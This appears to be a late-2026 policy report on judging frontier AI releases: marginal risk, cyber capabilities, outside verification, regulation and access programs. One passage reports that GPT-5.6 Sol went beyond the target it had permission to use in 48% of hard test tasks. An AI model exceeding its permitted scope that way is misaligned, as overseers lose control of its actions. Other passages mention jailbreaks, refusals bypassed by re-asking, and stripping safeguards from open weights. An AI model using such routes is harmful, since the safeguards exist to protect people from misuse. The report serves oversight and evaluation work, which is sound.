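It is much harder to say whose safeguards are stronger. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5's safeguards were the most robust of any model it tested, but the only other models Anthropic names when it reports this are its own. The UK institute warned against comparing the time it spent on Fable 5 with its tests of other safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. In a fair comparison, the same testers would spend the same number of hours on the same tasks against both companies' products. They would also measure how much legitimate work each product blocks, since a company can make its safeguards look stronger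 just by blocking more.

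## Comparing a release with what is already available

When a public model's safeguards fail, its developer may argue that little harm follows, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument about the jailbreak that led the US government to suspend Fable 5. Checking such a claim means working out what attackers could already do and how much the new model adds.

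### What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what other tools already pose. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) based a method for assessing open-weight models on this idea. They ask how much such models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already make possible. Bommasani, Kapoor and others had proposed the comparison in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

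Arguments that a model is dangerous often leave out this comparison. A language model may give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but if the same information is already on the internet, the model's answer does not show that releasing the model adds risk. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six left out part of the analysis. The warnings in those six could still be right, but the studies alone did not show that open models had increased the risk.

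A developer deciding on a release can make the comparison in four steps:

1. Name the threat. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws, writing exploits and creating malware each need separate evidence. The developer also has to say who the attackers are, since a government has better tools already than a lone hacker.
2. Choose the baseline, meaning the tools these attackers can really use today, with their prices and safeguards.
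3. Measure what the new model adds on the same tasks: how much more often attackers succeed, how much faster, or how much more cheaply.
4. Count how many more people could carry out the attack.

Kapoor and colleagues also ask how well society already defends itself, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Their method does not weigh benefits against risks, so it cannot settle a release decision by itself.

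The baseline can determine the result of the comparison. A developer can compare a public release with the world as it is, or with a more restricted release of the same model. The second comparison requires checking how well the restricted version's safeguards work, because closed access is not automatically safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

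In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. But the researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Two years later, both assumptions are in doubt. Anthropic tried to preserve defenders' advantage by giving them Mythos Preview first.

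### Why wider access can matter more than better performance

Suppose 200 attackers can afford an existing hacking tool and know how to use it. A new model works only slightly better, but it is cheap and simple enough for 4,000 attackers to use.

| | Existing tool | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers able to use it | 200 | 4,000 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 10% | 12% |
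| Successful attacks each year | 200 | 4,800 |

If only the original 200 attackers switched to the new model, they would carry out 240 successful attacks, 40 more than before. The other 4,560 successful attacks would come from people who previously had no usable tool. A developer that compared only the success rates would report an increase of 2 percentage points and miss nearly all of the added harm.

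A developer can count its customers, but it rarely knows how many of them would attack someone or already had a comparable tool. With open weights, the skill needed to remove safeguards does not limit the number of attackers for long. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download.

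The same reasoning helps developers grade a jailbreak reported after release, since one that unlocks only widely available help does little damage.

### Whether Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5, a public model, on April 23, 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic said it would withhold Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Anthropic was withholding a capability that people could already buy.

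Some tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has six hacking tasks that it estimates would each take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, under a tight token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. Because both models solved nearly all the tasks, the test cannot show which is better.

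Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. With so few attempts, equally capable models would often differ by this much. Mythos Preview was also the only model to finish the industrial network, Cooling Tower.

Epoch AI's June review separated finding flaws from exploiting them, which makes the evidence clearer. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, but its lead at finding them was uncertain.

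The strongest sign of a leap in finding flaws was a surge in reports. In April, 21 notable organizations recorded 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had also given its partners usage credits, so the surge could reflect heavier searching as well as a better model. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

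Curl's code was a harder test because other AI tools had reportedly searched it already. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems to a "more advanced degree than the other tools". But curl is only one program, and other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

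Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably did better because it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity more accurately. These improvements can still matter a great deal, because people have to check each report. A fairer test would give Mythos Preview and an earlier model the same programs and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one found.

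An argument from marginal risk would therefore have been fairly strong for letting the public use Mythos Preview to find flaws, but weak for letting them use it to write exploits. Anthropic later made a similar distinction for its public models, which may search source code but not write exploits.

### What the absence of a disaster can show

Some skeptics added that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. When Epoch AI discussed this argument on June 11, the model had been out for seven weeks. If a release like this caused one disaster a year on average, the chance of seeing none in seven weeks would be *e*^(−7/52), or about 87%, by the formula used earlier for universal jailbreaks. Seven weeks without a disaster would therefore be likely even if the release were that dangerous. Ruling out a rate of one disaster a year, at 95% confidence, would take about three years without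 one.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 only with safeguards, which the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". A period without major incidents after that launch is some evidence about the model and its safeguards together, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if someone had released Mythos Preview, which was better at writing exploits, with no safeguards.

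Attackers may also not have needed new exploits. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argued in September that opportunistic criminals were doing well enough with years-old flaws. He saw evidence that they used AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of attacks, but saw no increase in their use of previously unknown flaws. If he is right, a model's ability to write new exploits adds less risk today than its test scores suggest. That could change if companies fix the old flaws, or if AI makes new flaws easier to use than old ones.

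Open-weight models are a better test, because users can remove their safeguards. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He thought GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, had reached the same level, and that there was little public sign of change more than a month after its weights came out.

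A wave of critical flaw disclosures, which people called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He expected an expensive period of repair, but still saw a difference between overworked technology companies and failing public infrastructure.

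The October disclosures don't refute his original argument, because defenders find flaws too, and a count of disclosures doesn't show which models people used. The quiet month before them doesn't support it much either. Defenders had spent months using restricted models to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared. If Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, attackers would have had them before most of that work was done. Part of the calm after GLM-5.3 may therefore be due to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

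Researchers could learn more by studying smaller events than by waiting for a catastrophe. For example, they could track how soon attacks follow a published patch and how often investigators find AI-written exploits in real break-ins.

### Rules that let developers respond to rivals

Three large developers' safety policies include a comparison with rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

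Google DeepMind took a looser approach in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It recommended some protections to the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on what others do. Anthropic's 2026 policy also allows comparisons with rivals, but requires higher-level approval when those comparisons play a major role.

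There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If attackers can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards on another mostly inconvenience honest customers. A careful developer that holds back alone may also lose business and influence to a careless one, without making anyone safer.

When developers justify a release by comparing it with what is already available, each can cite the others. Suppose company A weakens its safeguards slightly, and company B cites A when it does the same. A can then cite B when it releases its next model. Each company may be right that its own step adds little risk, but the total risk keeps growing. The same happens when a developer compares each model only with the previous one.

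OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this when both companies use safeguards. The promise offers little protection when the rival publishes open weights, because almost any safeguard on a hosted model is stronger than one that users can remove. In that case, the only remaining limit is OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk.

Developers could reduce the problem by reporting two comparisons, one with today's tools and one with the tools available on a fixed earlier date. The second would show how far the whole industry had advanced since that date.

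### Distillation and the allegation about Kimi K3

A public release can also raise the baseline by helping other developers build more capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one so that it gains some of the existing model's abilities. Any company that can buy enough answers from a public model can try this without having its weights. Rivals may then offer similar abilities partly because the public model was released.

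On July 22, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its model Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, questioned the timing. Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, which he considered too little time to collect its answers, train a model on them and release it.

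The dates support his doubt. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, just over six weeks before Kratsios spoke, and the model was off the market for part of that time. Moonshot could hardly have built all of Kimi K3 from Fable 5's answers in that period. It might still have used some of them late in training, but Kratsios claimed much more than that. Anthropic keeps traffic for its most capable models for 30 days, so its records could show whether anyone had collected answers on a large scale, if it checked them within that time.

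The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together. The results were published on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open-weight model yet at offensive hacking tasks but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits.

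The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. This would make sense if Moonshot had trained on Fable 5's public answers, which would have contained little exploit writing because Anthropic's classifiers blocked it. But a model that was simply less capable would also be expected to do poorly at exploitation, so the weak results are poor evidence of distillation.

Safeguards on a public model may limit what rivals can copy from it, but they probably won't block everything. A rival that copies the model's programming and reasoning skills will also get some hacking ability, just as Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits without training on cybersecurity tasks.

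### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models are the most important part of the baseline, because nobody can withdraw them or add safeguards to every copy. OpenAI had to consider this before it released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Developers can estimate the worst case for such a release by retraining the model for misuse and comparing the result with other open and closed models.

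Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese open-weight models, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could still add new biological capabilities, and it released the model. The comparison with other open models supports that decision better than the comparison with OpenAI's closed model, because OpenAI could keep safeguards on the closed model but not on downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

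Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

| Published | Source | Ability compared | Estimated lag |
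|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures suggest that open models are further behind at hacking than they are in general. They do not show that the cyber gap widened between July and October, because the two groups used different tests. The October estimate, which is for GLM-5.3, also puts Lambert's argument in some doubt, because a lag of 6 to 7 months would place the model around or somewhat below the level of Mythos Preview at launch.

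Lag also doesn't measure price. In the July tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could run the cheaper model about 45 times as often. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the AISI testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

GLM-5.3 can also do serious work at a modest price. Epoch AI used it to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six browser releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in the source code, but users had not yet received them. Although an attacker would have to lure people to a malicious website, a developer assessing a new model in late 2026 still has to include this ability in its baseline, which it could not have done in April.

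Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access and finally published the weights. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but far less control than they would have had if the weights had stayed private.

In a framework written with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, Z.AI recommends basing scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues call for the most intensive testing when the open model exceeds them, and lighter measures when it is well below them. That saves effort on harmless models, but the comparison is a poor measure of danger when closed models are improving quickly. An open model could stay six months behind and still become able to cause severe harm. The best closed models also have safeguards that limit what attackers can do with them. The framework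 partly allows for this by recommending stricter capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

By December, the best closed models had become much more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a practice network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in June, never broke in.

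By November, open models had reached the level of June's best closed model, Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally on three new practice networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

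This weakens the case for restricting Mythos 5's ability to attack such networks, since anyone with enough computing power can now download a comparable model, but it does not yet justify removing the cyber safeguards from Fable 5. Writing new exploits is a different skill from attacking a practice network, and Kimi K3 had been far behind the leading American models at it. Running a very large open model also takes hardware and skill that a Claude subscriber does not need. Anthropic would have to compare the two models at exploit writing, at equal cost, and estimate how many attackers can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would also have to repeat the comparison for Fable 5.2, whose underlying model is stronger than Mythos 5.

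## Who checks the claims before release

Anthropic states in the system cards for Fable 5 and Opus 5 that it ran most of the tests itself, so anyone judging whether these models were safe to release has to rely mainly on Anthropic. Outsiders checked some of the claims, but they saw different versions of the models, and much of what the public knows about their findings comes from Anthropic's summaries.

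### Three claims that need different checks

A developer that sells a model close in capability to a restricted one usually claims that the model is nearly as useful, that its dangerous abilities are limited, and that its safeguards are strong.

Claims about usefulness are the easiest to check. Outsiders can buy the public product and test it on realistic tasks, but they need access to the restricted model to compare the two.

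To check a dangerous ability, testers need a version with the safeguards off, specialist skills and plenty of time.

To check the safeguards, testers need access to the same ones customers will face and permission to attack them without losing their accounts. The model behind the safeguards must also be able to do what the testers ask, or a failed attack is no evidence that the safeguards work.

"Externally tested" can refer to different kinds of tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, examined whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, so its findings are not evidence about hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards, which reveals little about how dangerous the model would be without them.

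### The checkers and their access

| Checker | What it tested | Version it saw | Time | Who paid | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own teams | All three claims | Any, including versions without safeguards | Throughout development | The developer | What the developer chose to publish |
| Hired red-teamers | Cyber safeguards of Fable 5 and Opus 5 | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's; an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 | Fable 5: 20 hours to about 10 days; Opus 5: 16 to about 100 hours | Anthropic | Anthropic's summaries |
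| Early customers | Usefulness of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | Pre-launch versions | Varied | Varied | Their own impressions |
| METR | Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research | A pre-release snapshot | Not disclosed, but METR wanted more | Not disclosed | An excerpt in Anthropic's system card |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking by Mythos 5, Opus 5 and OpenAI's models; Fable 5's safeguards | Early checkpoints of the Claude models; Fable 5's launch safeguards | Safeguards: a few hours, then about two days | UK government | Its own text in Anthropic's cards, and its own reports |
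| CAISI | Fable 5's safeguards | Safeguards from before and after a repair in June | Not disclosed | US government | One sentence by Anthropic |
| Benchmark groups | Usefulness of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Mostly public products | No limit set by the developer | Mostly the groups themselves | Whatever they chose to publish |

Anthropic's own teams have the best access and the strongest reasons to want a favorable result. They also make ordinary mistakes that outsiders can rarely catch. In June, Anthropic found that one of its AI research tests had run on different processors at different times. When it repeated the test on the same hardware throughout, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from the 42-fold reported in its system card to 61-fold, though the general trend across models held up.

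Some in-house tests involve outside experts. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, graded Mythos 5's RNA designs on a task that used unpublished data. In another exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus, and independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist scored higher than all three teams with one. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign that the model might replace scarce experts, the ability it worries about most in biology. Outside graders can produce results that are inconvenient for the developer, even when the developer designs the exercise.

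Hired red-teamers have less freedom, because Anthropic gives them example tasks and summarizes their results. It does report failures, including the Firefox exploit that Trajectory Labs produced. It also reports that another firm, ALICE, found that borderline requests were blocked inconsistently but could not complete any of the assigned tasks. Readers cannot compare Anthropic's few sentences with the firms' full reports, which is a bigger problem than the firms being paid, since payment alone doesn't discredit their work.

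METR called its work on Mythos 5 a preliminary evaluation. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. Mythos 5 also misread some subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR had wanted to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities but could not, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

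Anthropic accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. But METR relied partly on evidence Anthropic gave it, so the two conclusions are not fully independent.

The UK institute could choose its own tests of hacking ability. Anthropic printed the institute's findings on Opus 5 word for word, so readers could see that they did not fully match Anthropic's own. But the institute had to work with early versions of the model and had too little time before launch.

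The public knows much less about CAISI's work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was returning Fable 5 to the market after its suspension, so it had a clear interest in reporting a good result. It did not describe CAISI's methods or say whether "extraordinarily strong" was CAISI's wording.

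Early customers can notice things that benchmarks miss. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) described using the model before launch and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though still well behind in some areas. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra and called it a fully capable AI engineer. But developers choose who gets early access, and trials like these are rarely controlled comparisons. Developers also choose which customers to quote, as OpenAI did in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

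Benchmark groups can test a public product without the developer's permission and publish unfavorable results. But they are not always financially independent. For example, OpenAI funded Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems.

### Fewer outside checks on near-equal models

Opus 5 had fewer outside checks than Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Opus 5 system card has no section on METR and reports no attempt by the UK institute to break the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic also skipped expert red-teaming in biology. Contractors did attack the cyber safeguards on an earlier snapshot that Anthropic considers representative of the final model.

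Anthropic tested Opus 5 less because it relied on its earlier assessments of more capable models. As a result, outsiders do the least work on models whose release depends on a comparison with more capable ones, so they are less likely to find errors in that comparison.

Anthropic's promise to give the US government early access has the same weakness, because it covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. A model slightly weaker than Mythos 5 might not qualify, even if it were the most dangerous model the public could use without Fable 5's stricter safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice likewise lets a company skip independent evaluation of a given risk before release if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

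A modest remedy would be to give outside testers a few days with each nearly as capable model and the restricted model it is compared with. They would need to repeat only the tests most likely to reveal a difference, not the whole assessment.

### Why outsiders often cannot verify the comparison

Outsiders who want to repeat a comparison with a restricted model face several obstacles:

- **They cannot use the restricted model.** A benchmark group can buy access to Opus 5, but not to Mythos 5. It has to copy Mythos 5's score from Anthropic, which may have used different tools or time limits.
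- **They cannot switch off the safeguards.** An ordinary customer who ran an exploit test on Fable 5 would mostly measure how its classifiers and the older fallback model behave. Anthropic does lift some blocks for approved security professionals, but this does not give every researcher the version used in its tests.
- **They cannot see the results for each task.** Without them, nobody can check the developer's totals or calculate the uncertainty properly.

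OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra shows how these problems combine. The company tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This would be an important improvement, but repeating the comparison would require both OpenAI's test and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers cannot buy.

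A discrepancy in Anthropic's figures shows why results for each task matter. In June, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 found at least a crash on 61.5% of the targets in its OSS-Fuzz hacking test. In July, it reported a score of 38.5% for the same model, on a test it described in almost the same words. The two figures add up to 100%, so the July figure may be the share of targets on which the model found nothing. If so, Opus 5, which scored 79.4%, improved on Opus 4.8 by about 18 points, not 41. Anyone with the results for each target could check this in minutes.

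Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private, because publishing hacking tasks could help attackers and let later models train on the answers. But a developer can replace the task names with numbers and publish only which tasks each model solved. It can also give a trusted tester both models, as Anthropic did when the UK institute tested Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on the same networks.

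### A near-tie on an index and a 17-point gap at work

Claims about usefulness are easier to check, but a single score can still be misleading. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general capability index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A company that used the general index to choose a programming assistant would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

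Epoch AI also tests models on work its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the models have to gather context and use tools, and that Epoch AI judges the models' work by the standards it expects of human work. This takes more effort than an automated benchmark, but it measures abilities that are hard to grade automatically.

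| Round | Model | General index | Epoch AI's real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | About level with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |

In October, the two leading models were close on the index and tied on Epoch AI's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November the newer models were again close on the index, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on the work. Nothing in the index indicated that the second comparison would turn out so differently.

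A high mathematics score can offset a weaker programming score in a general index, and developers can train models to do well on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Real work also requires judgment about what matters. On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. None of the six models tested met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

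The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. A developer that used a model to grade this kind of test could therefore miss shortcomings that human graders found.

Epoch AI's result does not prove that Fable 5.2 is more useful in general, since the tasks come from one research organization. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. They considered Google's Gemini 4 Neon much improved but still overrated.

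Anyone who claims that two models are nearly equal therefore needs to specify for what kind of work. In this case, outsiders could discover the difference because both models were sold publicly. If one of the models had been Mythos 5.2, outsiders would have had to rely on Anthropic's comparison.

### The June 2 executive order

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government had a formal but voluntary plan for early testing. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, after the White House postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

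The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a testing process with these steps:

1. Agencies measure the hacking abilities of AI models with classified tests.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
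4. Developers and the government can choose those partners together.

The order specifically does not authorize requiring developers to get a license or other permission before release. It is also a limited check on public models because the early access comes before a model goes to trusted partners, when the developer may not have finished the public safeguards. The tests are classified, so the public may never learn the results, although agencies can share them with developers and researchers.

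Testing was voluntary, but the government could still stop a release through export controls. Ten days after the order, it imposed the controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers therefore risked a sudden ban and had no public standard for how to avoid one.

### Anthropic's commitments to the US government

When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic made four commitments:

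- Give government partners earlier access to frontier models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff to help.
- Tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for testing.
- Provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- Work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

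The first commitment could fix an important weakness in the order because it covers the safeguards as well as the model. The offer of staff and computing power also matters, since testers who lack either may underestimate what a model can do. But Anthropic set no minimum testing period and did not promise to publish the results or to wait for the government's approval. Even if a government tester found a serious problem, these commitments would let Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

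Anthropic also called for strong regulation that applies such rules equally to all frontier developers. Without it, a developer that allows thorough testing could release its models later than one that doesn't.

### Duties under California and EU rules

Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, which can fine them for breaking these rules. The law does not let California approve or reject a model before release.

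The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that follow the Code of Practice also commit to independent outside evaluations, except when a model is similarly safe to an existing one or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They report to the AI Office when they put a model on the market, but do not have to wait for its permission. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand changes and, if necessary, have the provider restrict or withdraw the model, but this could happen after customers have started using it.

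### The bills before Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in who would test the models and when a developer would need permission.

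The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The original version, introduced in July, called for model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would lead the government to block its model.

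The MONITOR Act also uses independent verification organizations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before public release or internal use, and models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. Anthropic released Fable 5 and upgraded it twice in five months. At that pace, several generations of models could reach the public before the full testing system started.

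| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement or promise | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | In force | Voluntary early access for the government | No |
| Anthropic's commitments | Voluntary | Early access, information sharing and help with testing | No |
| California law | In force | Publication of safety plans and risk summaries; incident reports | No |
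| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | Risk assessment, safeguards and reports to the AI Office | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and binding standards | Yes |

The power to block a release is useful only if the testing behind it is reliable. If companies choose and pay their own verifiers, those verifiers may worry about losing customers when they report problems. Government evaluators avoid that conflict, but they need enough experts and could face political pressure. Each of the bills would work better if it guaranteed evaluators time to test, access to models without safeguards, and the right to publish their main findings.

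Some outside auditing may start sooner. The White House SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. How much these audits add will depend on what the auditors can see and publish.

### What to ask of a verification statement

A statement that outsiders have verified a model should answer at least these questions:

1. Which claim did they check: usefulness, a dangerous ability or the safeguards?
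2. Who chose and paid them, and could they publish without the developer's approval?
3. Which version did they test, were its safeguards on, and what changed before release?
4. How many hours did they have, and which tools and computing budget?
5. If they compared two models, did they test both on the same tasks under the same conditions?
6. What did they find, including successful attacks, and what could they not determine?

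METR's statement on Mythos 5 covers much of this. METR identifies the ability it tested, gives the number of software tasks, describes some of the model's successes and failures, and acknowledges that it could not set an upper limit. The statement leaves out how many hours METR had and what Anthropic told it. Anthropic's sentence about CAISI identifies the safeguards tested and gives a favorable verdict, but no test results, hours or methods. On its own, that sentence should add little confidence that Fable 5 was safe to release.

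## Deciding who gets access and when to widen it

A developer that keeps an ability out of its public model still has to decide which customers may use it. In April 2026, Anthropic chose its partners itself. By October, it was taking applications from individual researchers on ordinary paid plans. OpenAI built a similar system, and for two weeks in the summer the US government helped decide who could use one of its models.

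### Six decisions in an access program

A developer has to decide which ability to withhold, who needs it, how to identify applicants, what they may do, what to log and what ends their access. Anthropic and OpenAI have published partial answers for cybersecurity. The table draws on rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and from OpenAI's Daybreak, a program for trusted cybersecurity users.

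| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability withheld | Work that public safeguards block, such as testing exploits | The same kind of work, plus models trained specially for cybersecurity |
| Who needs it | Defense Access: security teams and individual researchers. Red Team Access: professional attack testers. Specialized Access: teams that test systems such as power grids | Daybreak Blue: defenders. Daybreak Red: organizations that test attacks or research flaws |
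| Identification | Individuals: photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations: legal name, address and registration number | Individuals: an identity check and a hardware security key. Organizations: a separate review |
| Permitted use | The applicant's own systems and independent bug hunting; client work needs separate approval | Systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test; no resale |
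| Logging | Required, with some exemptions | Approval does not include an exemption from data retention |
| End of access | Anthropic may withdraw it "in our sole discretion" if it sees policy violations | Individuals lose it if they don't meet the account security rules |

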